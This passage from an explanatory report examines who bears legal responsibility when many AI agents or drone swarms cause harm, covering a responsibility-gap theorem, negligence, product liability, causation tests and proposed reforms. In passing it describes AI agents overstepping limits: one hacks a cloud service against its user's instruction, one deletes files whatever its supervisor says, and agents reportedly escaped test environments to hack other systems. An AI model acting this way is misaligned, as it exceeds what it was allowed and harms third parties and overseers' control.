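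The rest of the proof is short. C_min is the smallest loop that contains both people and AI agents, and |C_min| is the number of its members, counting both. The proof concerns an outcome that only the members of this loop can affect, so under the first axiom only they can have shares. If the lowest product is Λ, each of them can bear at most 1 − Λ, and together they can bear at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ). This total falls below 100% when Λ is greater than the threshold, which the paper calls the Accountability Horizon:

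1 − 1/|C_min|

In the loop with one doctor and two agents, |C_min| is 3 and the threshold is about 0.67. If each agent has autonomy scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72, which is above the threshold. Each of the three members can then bear at most 28% of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 84%, and the remaining 16% belongs to nobody. If each agent's scores are 0.7 and 0.8, the product is 0.56 and there is no shortfall. If one agent's product is 0.72 and the other's is 0.56, the lower one is compared with the threshold, so the theorem does not apply.

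| Members of the smallest mixed loop | Threshold | Lowest product | Most that one member can bear | Most that all can bear | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 44% | 132% | None |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 28% | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 44% | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 28% | 280% | None |

The last two rows show that, under the theorem, responsibility becomes easier to divide as the loop grows, because more members can take a share. People who worry about the problem of many hands usually fear the opposite. One sentence in the paper states the effect of loop size backwards, but the formula is clear.

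Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 simulated groups, each with five people and five agents. They drew the autonomy scores and the connections at random, then calculated the shortfall with the formula above. Every group above its threshold had a shortfall and no group below it did. Any correct program would produce this result, because the threshold and the shortfall come from the same formula. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the simulations test only whether the model is internally consistent. They have not measured the autonomy of any real system, and the scores in their examples of a hospital and a trading firm are invented.

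The theorem also has little bearing on leaderless groups, because it requires a person in the loop. In the hospital example, two AI agents form a loop that the calculation excludes. A swarm out of contact with its commander has only loops between AI agents. In case C, an owner and his agent may form a loop, but thousands of agents outside it helped to bring down the prescription service, so the proof does not cover that failure.

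### What the axioms leave out

The foreseeability axiom is the main problem, and it can produce a gap without any AI. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, killing the stranger. The man could foresee a one-in-six chance of this, so under the axiom he can bear at most 17% of the responsibility. Nobody else contributed, so the other 83% belongs to no one, although there is no feedback loop and any court would hold the man fully responsible.

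The example also undermines the other half of the paper's result, that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold or where there are no mixed loops. The proof for this half assumes that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 100%, but in the revolver example they add up to 17%.

High autonomy alone also does not show that nobody could foresee the outcome, because the definitions allow an agent to ignore its supervisor and still behave predictably. If tests show that an agent deletes unused files every Friday whatever anyone tells it, its executive autonomy may be high, but its behavior on Friday is foreseeable.

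Existing law does not fit the axioms very well either. In many cases courts require that a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk, but they do not scale the defendant's responsibility to the risk's probability. Under strict liability, a court might not consider foreseeability at all.

Attributability is closer to ordinary legal thinking, though the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted superiors without proof that their failures caused the crimes. The axiom also gives a strange result for the four commanders. No single commander's refusal would have changed the outcome, so on the paper's measure of causal effect none of them can have a share. Tibebu and Shemtaga say they based the axiom on a legal test that counts someone as a cause if he was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce the harm. That test more sensibly counts all four commanders as causes. Any three of them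 had enough drones for the attack and any two did not, so each was a necessary part of a sufficient group.

Of the four axioms, completeness is the furthest from criminal law, where defendants do not divide a fixed quantity of guilt. Two people who commit a murder together can each be fully guilty, and after an honest mistake it may be that no one is guilty. Joint and several liability, which can make each of several wrongdoers pay the whole loss, does not require a single responsible party or a neat division either. The paper mentions it as a precedent for what could work above its threshold. The main proof needs only the three axioms other than non-vacuity.

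Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the result depends on their choices. If it were enough to assign 84% of the responsibility, the threshold for a loop of three would rise to 0.72. If a group as a whole could hold responsibility, the impossibility result would no longer hold. They also conclude that audits and transparency cannot restore accountability at a fixed level of autonomy, but this is partly true by definition, because making an agent's beliefs more visible to its supervisor lowers its epistemic autonomy. If that score falls from 0.8 to 0.7 in the example above, the product falls from 0.72 to 0.63, which is below the threshold.

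The proof of an accountability gap depends on three assumptions: responsibility must add up to 100%, no individual's share may exceed their foresight, and the foresight of everyone involved adds up to less than 100%. If all three hold, some responsibility belongs to no one. This is a problem for dividing blame in proportion to foresight, but it does not rule out courts or legislators assigning responsibility in some other way.

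It also does not settle what is missing in case C. There is a gap in criminal guilt, but courts already accept similar gaps when careful people unknowingly cause harm together. The lack of a public explanation is harder to defend. Each owner can say what his own agent did, and the combined logs might show how the repeated requests spread, but no one has a duty to collect those logs or to answer for what they reveal.

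## Who pays: civil liability for harm done by many agents

The injured patients in case B and the bereaved families in case C have better prospects in a civil court than a prosecutor would in a criminal one, partly because they only need to show that their claim is more likely true than not. But Solicitors Journal found no decided case directly about loss caused by an AI agent, so lawyers have to reason from general rules.

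In 2026, two expert groups examined how existing law applies to harm caused by AI. In Singapore, IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarized discussions among more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials in May. In July, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement on unintended harm drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Neither document binds a court. Both conclude that existing law can handle many cases, though the Singapore group worried more about how hard and expensive it would be for victims to prove their claims.

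Both groups start with contracts. The hospital in case B can sue the company under their storage agreement, unless it limits the company's liability. But a contract generally protects only the parties to it. The patients have no contract with the company, and the families in case C have none with the agents' owners, so they need other grounds to sue.

### Carelessness

Negligence is the most general ground for civil liability. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss.

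In case B, the patients could argue that a careful company would have tested the fleet as a group, kept backups, or required approval before agents deleted medical records. The company might reply that nobody could have foreseen that its checking agents would treat a file's appearance on two lists as confirmation. The Singapore group's analysis suggests that this reply would fail. Generally, the type of harm must be foreseeable, but the way it came about need not be. A company that lets agents delete clients' files can foresee that they will delete the wrong ones.

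The UKJT similarly considers developers and deployers "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). Emergent harm is therefore less of an obstacle to liability in civil law than in criminal law, where the prosecution had to prove what a particular manager knew.

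The patients may also be able to sue the hospital. Some duties are non-delegable, meaning that whoever owes them remains responsible after handing the work to someone else. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UKJT thinks a hospital that owes patients such a duty is likely to be liable for harm by an AI tool even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) adds that the hospital could then seek a contribution from the developer. But the UKJT's example is a diagnostic tool, and a court might consider file storage less integral to treatment.

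Case C is much harder. The Singapore group discussed a user, Alice, who asks her agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The cloud service that holds her details is down, so the agent hacks into it and exposes other customers' documents, even though Alice had told it to ask before taking any high-impact action. The group doubted that the agent's provider owed those customers a duty, since that might mean owing one to everyone. It also accepted that everyone involved might have taken reasonable care.

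The owners in case C could say the same. Their agents sent repeated requests to a slow service, as most people would. The Singapore group suggested judging users of a general-purpose agent by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", who probably wouldn't know that repeated requests can bring a service down. Software engineers know this, and commonly make programs wait longer after each failed attempt. A developer who sold agents without such a limit is therefore a better target for a claim, as is a firm that ran a large number of them. The families may have the strongest claim against the prescription service itself, if it had no protection against a flood of requests.

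If everyone was careful, the families cannot recover damages in negligence. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UKJT as saying that "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

### Defective products

Product liability can help a claimant when nobody was careless. It is usually a form of strict liability, so the claimant has to prove only that a product was defective and caused the damage.

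The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends these rules to software. EU member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. When judging this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may only need to show that they are likely.

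This suits case B well. The directive treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and a court could regard the whole fleet as one product. The patients would then not have to identify a faulty agent, because a fleet that erases medical records while in use is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. They could claim for their injuries, but the hospital could not claim for the lost data, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive also does not cover money that an agent loses for its user.

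In case C, nobody manufactured the network, and each agent would have been harmless alone. The families could argue that an agent sold for use on open networks is defective if it can resend requests without limit. If several manufacturers' agents were defective in this way and contributed to the same deaths, the directive would make the manufacturers jointly and severally liable. But it would not apply to the owners, who manufactured nothing, or to volunteers who supplied free software outside any commercial activity.

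The rules are less favourable elsewhere. Whittaker reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that Britain's Consumer Protection Act covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Act could cover a drone swarm, but probably not the fleet in case B. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the Act. Singapore's product liability laws do not cover losses from AI.

American courts decide case by case whether software is a product or a service, and a service provider is normally liable only for negligence. Law professor Ryan Calo, interviewed in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers.

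The United States also has special rules on components. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog in June 2026, argues that these rules assume fixed parts chosen in advance, whereas agents choose one another while they work. She imagines Company X's agent handing a task to Company Y's agent, which then calls on Company Z's. A court would have to decide whether X had "assembled" a product from parts it never selected. In a leaderless group, there may be no first agent whose developer could be treated as the assembler.

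### Owners as employers

An employer generally pays for the wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It would be an attractive model for AI agents, since an owner could not avoid paying by showing that they had chosen and supervised the agents well.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) thinks English law does not allow anyone to be held vicariously liable for what an AI system does. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, and an AI system is not a person and cannot commit a legal wrong. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

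Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, are more receptive. They apply American rules on principals, who delegate tasks, and the agents who carry them out. A principal may be liable for negligently selecting or supervising an agent, and may be vicariously liable for the agent's wrongs. If a person picks the first agent and that agent picks others, Gabison and Xian think the later choices fall under negligent supervision.

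For case B, the first two routes add little to an ordinary negligence claim. The third would add a great deal, but Gabison and Xian assume that the principal has enough control for vicarious liability, and they concede that current AI agents cannot consent to an agency relationship as people do. Their analysis is also limited to systems of up to tens of agents with defined roles. They did not expect groups of a hundred or more to be widely used soon, but OpenAI has since used about 10,000 agents on one problem.

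In case C, each owner is the principal only of his own agent. Srinivasan similarly argues that the chain of authority breaks when agents delegate to other companies' agents without anyone's approval. She describes the law too narrowly when she says that a principal must have authorized the specific act, because employers can be liable even for acts they forbade. The more basic obstacle to liability in case C is that nobody hired the group.

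The network's host is another possible defendant. Gabison and Xian think its liability would depend on how much control it had over the agents. They note that courts have occasionally held platforms liable for encouraging others' wrongs, such as copyright infringement. A host that only carried the tip about resending requests is less likely to be held liable than one that promoted it.

### Three firms and one failure

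A claimant who gets past these obstacles and shows that several owners were careless must still prove that each owner's carelessness caused the loss, which is difficult when their contributions overlap.

In a small version of case C, three firms, Elm, Oak and Pine, own all the agents. As before, the prescription service can handle 10,000 requests a minute, and pharmacies send 6,000. Each firm has carelessly failed to limit its agents, and each firm's agents send another 2,500. The total is 13,500, the service fails, and a patient dies. One firm's agents alone would have brought the total to only 8,500, which the service could have handled.

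Courts normally ask whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. Without Elm's agents, the service would still have received 11,000 requests and failed. The same is true of Oak's and Pine's. On this test none of the three caused the death, although it would not have happened if none of them had been involved.

Under the test that counted all four drone commanders as causes, a defendant's conduct is instead a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce the harm. The pharmacies' requests plus Elm's and Oak's come to 11,000, which is enough to cause the failure. Without Elm's, they come to 8,500, which is not enough. Elm's carelessness therefore counts as a cause under this test, and the same reasoning applies to Oak and Pine.

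The two tests agree in some cases and not in others:

| Requests a minute from Elm, Oak and Pine | Total with pharmacies | Causes on the but-for test | Causes on the sufficient-set test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500, 1,500 and 1,500 | 10,500 | All three | All three |
| 2,500, 2,500 and 2,500 | 13,500 | None | All three |
| 2,500, 2,500 and 500 | 11,500 | Elm and Oak | Elm and Oak, if each firm's requests count as one block |

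Under English law, if several people each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, a court may hold each liable for having "materially contributed" to it, even if no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Judges have mostly used this principle in cases of industrial disease and clinical negligence. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UKJT sees "no reason in principle" why it could not apply to AI.

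The UKJT illustrates the principle with two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, that carelessly release equal amounts of waste into a river. As Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the example, the two releases together push pollution above a threshold. If neither release would have done so alone, each is already a cause under the ordinary but-for test. The principle is needed when there are three plants and any two of the releases would have been enough.

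The last row of the table shows a problem with the sufficient-set test. Richard Wright, the American scholar who developed the test, would let courts count only part of another defendant's contribution. If a court counts 3,501 of Elm's and Oak's combined requests, Pine's 500 and the pharmacies' 6,000, the total is 10,001, one more than the service can handle, so Pine is a cause as well. The same reasoning would make an owner who sent a single request a cause of the whole failure.

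Courts avoid this result by ignoring very small contributions. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, excludes trivial contributions, and English judges require more than a negligible one, but neither rule sets a figure. If 5,000 careless owners each send one request, a court might dismiss every contribution as trivial and leave the family with nothing. Lawyers who sue over climate change face a similar problem, and Garden Court Chambers' *Material contribution* discusses the English principle as a possible answer.

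The result is better for the families if the harm would not have happened without one firm's agents, as in the earlier version of case C, where the service would have stayed up without the 1,500 requests a minute from one firm's agents. That firm was not the network's superior, but if it was careless, it is liable in negligence even on the strictest test of causation.

Joint and several liability applies only after a court has decided who is liable, and it determines how much the claimant can collect from each liable party. Suppose the patient's family lost $3 million, made up of $2 million in financial support and $1 million for the loss of his companionship. Elm, Oak and Pine were equally at fault, but Oak and Pine are bankrupt.

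| Rule | Elm pays | The family goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability for everything | $3 million | Nothing |
| Joint and several liability for financial loss only, as in California | $2.33 million | $0.67 million |
| Each firm pays only its own share | $1 million | $2 million |

If all three firms were solvent, the family would receive $3 million under any of these rules, and each firm would end up paying $1 million. The rule therefore determines who bears the risk that a wrongdoer cannot pay or cannot be found. In case C, with thousands of owners in several countries, this risk is large. But joint and several liability could make one small firm with good insurance pay almost the entire loss.

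### When there is no record

The case of Elm, Oak and Pine is easy because we know how many requests each firm's agents sent. Srinivasan argues that we usually lack this information. Exchanges between agents are typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct, so a claimant will find it nearly impossible to show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the fault. She thinks joint liability could work in theory but fails in practice without a record of the instructions and data passed between agents at each handoff.

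Gabison and Xian seem to expect the opposite. They say that when courts cannot separate the causes of a harm, they revert to joint and several liability. On this view, a missing record would make it easier to collect from any one defendant.

Both can be right, depending on which records are missing. If the logs show that all three firms' agents flooded the service but not how many requests each sent, the family can still recover everything from Elm. Only the firms need those numbers, to divide the damages among themselves. But if ten firms had agents on the network and no log shows whose agents resent requests, the family cannot prove that Elm contributed at all. A missing record also matters more when agents act in sequence. If Company Z's agent deleted a file because Company Y's agent had wrongly told it to, Z may not have been careless, and only the message between the agents would show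 this.

English judges read the evidence in the claimant's favour if the defendant's own breach of duty made proof difficult, as Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI*. The UKJT suggests doing the same where a developer should have recorded certain inputs but did not. The rule helps in case B if the company deleted agents' messages that it should have kept. In case C, it helps only if somebody had a duty to keep records.

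In the Fairchild case, several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and science could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease. British judges relaxed the usual test for causation, holding that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. The UKJT thinks the opacity of AI might lead a court to relax causation in a similar way. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. California's Supreme Court also eased the victim's burden of proof, by requiring each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. In both cases every defendant had been careless, so these rules would not apply to an owner who had taken reasonable care.

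An agent's own explanation of its actions is a poor substitute for a record of what it received. Alice's agent wrote down why it decided to hack the cloud service, but the Singapore group cautioned that such explanations do not always show what led to an action.

### The defence that the machine did it

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from AB 316, which added a section to the California Civil Code and has been in force since 1 January 2026. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

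The law bars one defense but does not create liability. In case B, the company could not defend itself by saying that the fleet had acted alone, but the patients would still have to prove negligence or a defect. An owner in case C would not need that defense, because the law would still let him argue that the service would have failed without his agent or that other people were more at fault.

Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which company is barred from the defence when three companies' agents interact. But the wording covers any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI, so it presumably bars all three. As she also points out, the law has no rule for dividing the loss among them.

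The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Case C shows that his worry is reasonable, although case B shows that existing law can apply more widely than his warning suggests.

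A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they did not reasonably limit their models' ability to hack. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. The Hawley-Murphy bill would not help the families in case C, where no agent hacked anything.

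The European Union planned separate rules on AI liability but withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying again. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament's centrist parties were divided over the idea in October.

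Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over agents that had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Fines may encourage companies to take more care, but they do not compensate victims.

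### Leaderless organizations in court

If the families in case C could sue the network as a single body, they would not have to prove what each owner contributed. American courts have allowed similar suits against decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). A DAO is an online group that runs software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and whose token holders vote on its decisions.

In 2022, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform. The platform's founders had transferred control from their company to the DAO, partly hoping to put it beyond regulators' reach. Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, but outside groups argued that it was only a technology and could not be sued. Judge William Orrick rejected this argument because he found that the token holders met California's definition of an unincorporated association, which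 is a group of people who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. He also allowed the commission to deliver the court papers through the DAO's help chat and online forum. In June 2023, he ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

The judgment was against the organization, not its individual members. Members of a partnership face more risk because each partner can be personally liable for all its debts. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners even if they did not intend to form a partnership.

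In a 2024 ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria applied this rule to Lido DAO, which runs a service for earning rewards on the cryptocurrency Ether. Andrew Samuels had lost money on Lido's tokens and claimed that Lido had sold them without registering them as securities law requires. Chhabria held that Samuels had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership and that three large investment firms were partners that took part in running it. He dismissed the claim against a fourth investor because the complaint said too little about its role. The ruling was preliminary, so Chhabria had to assume that Samuels's factual allegations were true.

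These cases show that a group does not escape liability by having no leader or by running on software, but they do not show that everyone who uses the same software belongs to a group. Each DAO had a name, funds and a business, and its token holders could vote on what it did. The owners in case C shared no business or profits and made no decisions together. Connecting an agent to a public network is closer to driving on a public road than to joining a partnership, even if the drivers together cause a traffic jam.

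By adopting the same tip, the agents did not agree on their owners' behalf to pursue a common purpose. Doug and Mira, the two agents that settled on a joint policy towards suspicious requests, came closer to an agreement, but a shared policy is not a business for profit.

The DAO rulings would fit a different kind of network, one whose owners share a business. Suppose 200 owners tell their agents to pool money, trade with it, vote on each trade and share the profits. A court could well find that the owners are partners, even if they have never met and no human has cast a vote, because each of them chose to join the business through an agent. Anyone wrongfully harmed by the group's trading could then try to recover the whole loss from any one owner.

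Extending this reasoning to looser networks could discourage owners from making them safer. When the regulator sued Ooki DAO, it defined the association as the token holders who had voted. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected to basing liability on voting. Under the same approach, an owner who helped set a limit on repeated requests might become liable for an agent network's failures, while one who ignored its governance would not.

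## Proposed changes to the law

Partnership law may apply to owners who go into business together through their agents. It does not help against the commander in case A, whose swarm attacked ambulances, or the unconnected owners in case C, whose agents brought down a prescription service. Lawyers have proposed many changes that might help. Some would keep a human superior and make it easier to convict or discipline him. Others would make the State pay, let courts examine the agents, or even let people sue them.

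To convict a commander for harm caused by a leaderless group, a prosecutor must prove an underlying crime, effective control and at least constructive knowledge. Most of the proposals supply only one of these elements.

### A duty to keep checking

The American law professor Peter Margulies proposes holding commanders to a standard he calls "dynamic diligence". Commanders would have to keep reassessing an autonomous weapon while their forces use it, adjust the limits on where and how long it operates, and have people available who can interpret what it is doing. A commander who neglected these duties could not plead ignorance of a fault that proper checks would have revealed.

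This supplies the required knowledge. It would be a bigger change at a court that followed the Čelebići judges, who refused to punish a mere failure to find things out, than under the "should have known" standard of Article 28(a). It seems fair, because a court would convict only commanders who had neglected something they could have done. In case A, a check after each earlier mission might have shown doubtful reports spreading from drone to drone, if someone had examined the swarm as a group. A check during the mission would probably have come too late.

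Even if judges recognized AI systems as "digital subordinates", as Scharf and Bazzy want, there would still be no underlying crime. The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, considers this fatal, because command responsibility "was never meant to create a fully independent source of liability". Scharf and Bazzy would also adapt accessory liability to AI, but that too requires someone else's crime. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, agree that the theory of command responsibility will have to change as commanders start to use distributed and cooperative systems.

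### Human control and the United Nations talks

Another approach leaves the rules on liability alone and changes which weapons a commander may use. In *Command Responsibility: A Model for Defining Meaningful Human Control*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, notes that commanders have always controlled the operation as a whole rather than each pull of a trigger. Miller therefore defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. The commander must understand what the weapon can and cannot do, explain this to their forces, and be able to limit at least when and where it operates. Someone must also be able to find out afterwards why the weapon did something unexpected.

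Miller gives the example of a weapon that hunts tanks and is slightly worse than a human at telling them from civilian vehicles. Its commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when traffic is light, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Suppose it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a tank. The commander should then expect ten wrongful attacks a day on a road past a town that carries 1,000 civilian vehicles a day, but only one every five nights on a remote stretch that carries 20 a night. Choosing where and when to use the weapon reduces the expected number of wrongful attacks, even though the weapon is no better at recognizing tanks and the commander gives it no orders about targets.

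This suits a leaderless swarm well, because a boundary around the whole swarm works however the drones divide the task. Miller would also have commanders decide beforehand what a supervised weapon should do if an enemy jams its communications. If the mission is lawful only under supervision, the weapon must stop attacking when it loses contact. That would partly close a loophole that might let a commander escape liability as a superior by sending out a swarm he cannot recall.

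Like Spadaro, Miller accepts that nobody may be liable for a weapon's first unforeseeable failure, which he compares to a satellite-guided bomb going astray. But a commander who then keeps using the weapon without an investigation may be criminally liable. If nobody can explain what an autonomous weapon did, the commander will probably have to restrict it severely or stop using it.

Miller goes too far in saying that an unintended action is truly unforeseeable only the first time. This is roughly right for a bomb with one faulty part, but a swarm's second failure may also be the first of its kind. A swarm might attack ambulances because one doubtful report spreads among the drones, and a month later attack a bus because half of them have lost contact with the rest. A court could answer that the first attack put the commander on notice that the swarm's interactions were unreliable in general,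 but under the reasoning in Krnojelac he would need some warning of the particular kind of harm.

Miller wrote with the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in mind, which take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The United States has objected there that "meaningful human control" is ambiguous, and prefers to speak of human judgment and of machines carrying out their commanders' intentions. In 2019, the States in the talks endorsed guiding principles. Under two of them, people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and such weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control.

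The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2022) found that the first principle was undisputed, but that the policy debate had included little discussion of how States would hold anyone responsible in practice. States later asked the group to formulate elements of a possible instrument by consensus, which allows a single State to block a proposal, and to report to the treaty's 2026 review conference. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, and the 2019 principles do not specify what a prosecutor must prove or who must compensate the victims. They also do not rule out leaderless swarms, as long as people remain in charge of the operation.

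### Convicting on a lesser guilty mind

Jain (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, doubts that one theory of responsibility can cover everyone who programs, sells, authorizes or uses an autonomous weapon. She imagines overlapping chains of criminal and civil responsibility. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, explains how Jain reworks two doctrines, command responsibility and perpetration through another person.

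Under the doctrine of innocent agency, if Grace mixes poison into the sugar and asks her unsuspecting ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea, she is guilty of the murder as though she had put it there herself. The doctrine could be applied to a weapon because it does not require the one who physically acts to be guilty of a crime. It also has a version for people who act through an organization, which ICC judges have described as control over a hierarchy whose members are interchangeable and comply almost automatically. The drones in a swarm are interchangeable but have no hierarchy among themselves, so a prosecutor would do better to treat the whole swarm as the commander's instrument.

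The remaining obstacle is the requirement of a guilty mind. Grace intended her husband to die, while the commander in case A wanted to destroy air-defence vehicles. Danaher concludes that courts would have to lower the requirement to recklessness or negligence if the weapon's behaviour is unpredictable. He points out that lawyers disagree about what recklessness means. A risk that seems substantial to a civilian may be routine to an officer. It is also unclear whether the officer must have foreseen harm to the particular victims or only some harm to civilians. And if foreseeing any risk is enough, commanders may stop using weapons that would have saved lives.

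Crootof opposes a negligence standard for war crimes, although it has precedents. A German court convicted a captain in 1921 of causing death through culpable negligence, and Azerbaijan and the Netherlands recognize war crimes committed negligently. But the law of war tolerates some unintended civilian deaths, and fatal accidents are common in war. If every careless accident were a crime, and superiors were also liable for their subordinates' carelessness, she thinks every commander would be a war criminal and prosecutors would choose cases for political reasons or bring none. She also sees no principled way to limit the standard to autonomous weapons, because carelessness with an ordinary bomb can kill just as many people.

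Her last point is her strongest, though legislatures fairly often single out dangerous activities. Many countries have special offences for careless driving but no equally serious ones for careless cycling. Unlike a gunner's carelessness, a single error can also be copied into every drone an army owns.

### The president of a supermarket chain

American food and drug law requires even less than negligence for a conviction. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in late 1971 and again in March 1972. Park testified that he had asked his staff about the problem, that they were dealing with it, and that he could have done nothing more constructive. The jury convicted him, and he paid a $250 fine.

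In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction by six votes to three. The prosecution had to prove that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so, but not that he knew about it. A defendant can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, thought the jury should have had to find Park at least negligent to convict him.

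This responsible corporate officer doctrine would fit case B better than anything in the Rome Statute. A legislature could make it an offence for a company's software to delete medical records without a person's approval. A court could then convict the manager with authority over the fleet without deciding what any agent "knew" or which one was at fault. The underlying violation in Park's case, keeping food where rodents could reach it, also required no guilty mind. The manager might plead that he was powerless because the fleet deleted the files in seconds, but the prosecutor would reply that he could have revoked its permission to delete them a month earlier.

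The doctrine may punish someone who has done nothing wrong. That is tolerable for a $250 fine but harder to accept for a prison sentence. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg company executives, Austin and Peter DeCoster, after a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty as responsible officers without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

The table shows how four standards apply to three versions of case A, assuming that a court accepts the attack on the ambulances as the kind of harm the offence covers and that the commander could have grounded the swarm beforehand.

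| What the prosecutor must prove | Careful tests had found no fault | The commander skipped tests that would have revealed the fault | He had seen the swarm attack dummy ambulances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge, as the ICC normally requires | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Recklessness | Not guilty | Guilty only if he knew of a serious risk | Guilty |
| Negligence | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
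| Power to prevent the harm and failure to do so, as in Park | Possibly guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

The standards differ most over the commander who skipped the tests. Critics of the present law usually have him in mind, and a negligence standard is enough to hold him responsible. The Park standard mainly extends responsibility to the commander who did the tests properly, and it is hard to see what he should have done differently.

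### An offence of failing to supervise

A legislature could instead punish the neglect itself. Germany's code of international crimes already does so in part. A superior who breaches his duty of supervision faces up to five years in prison if the breach is intentional and up to three if it is negligent, but only if a subordinate commits a crime. American military law has a broader offence, dereliction of duty, which covers a soldier who neglects his duties even if nobody else commits a crime.

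A new offence could punish anyone in charge of a fleet of agents for a serious failure to test the agents as a group, monitor them or remain able to stop them. Prosecutors would not have to prove an underlying crime. They also would not have to prove that the defendant had effective control when the harm occurred, because giving up that control could itself be the offence.

This is probably the fairest way to extend the criminal law. It convicts a person of what he did, neglecting a dangerous system, rather than of killing medics he never meant to harm. It can also treat two equally careless commanders alike when only one of their swarms hits an ambulance. Victims may find the sentence insultingly light, as prosecutors did when Orić received two years. The duty would also have to be specific enough for people to know when they have fulfilled it, which is difficult while engineers cannot verify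 a swarm's behaviour from the programming of its drones.

The offence can apply even if the group has no leader, but the law must give someone outside the group a duty to supervise it. In case C, that could be the network's host. Each owner could also have a duty to limit his own agent's requests, although courts would then be punishing thousands of people for a minor offence.

### Discipline without a conviction

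James Kraska of the US Naval War College denies that there is an accountability gap. He argues that a commander is always directly accountable for every weapon and method his forces use, including AI. By this he means something wider than criminal liability under the doctrine of command responsibility. A commander answers to his military and civilian superiors, who can impose political, institutional and legal sanctions without an underlying crime or proof of what he knew.

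Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes how armies and governments can hold inquiries, discipline individuals and reform their procedures when nobody had the intent that a crime requires. She calls this administrative accountability and thinks that lawyers too often dismiss it as trivial. In her view, setting up such procedures also creates a group of officials who take the law of war seriously.

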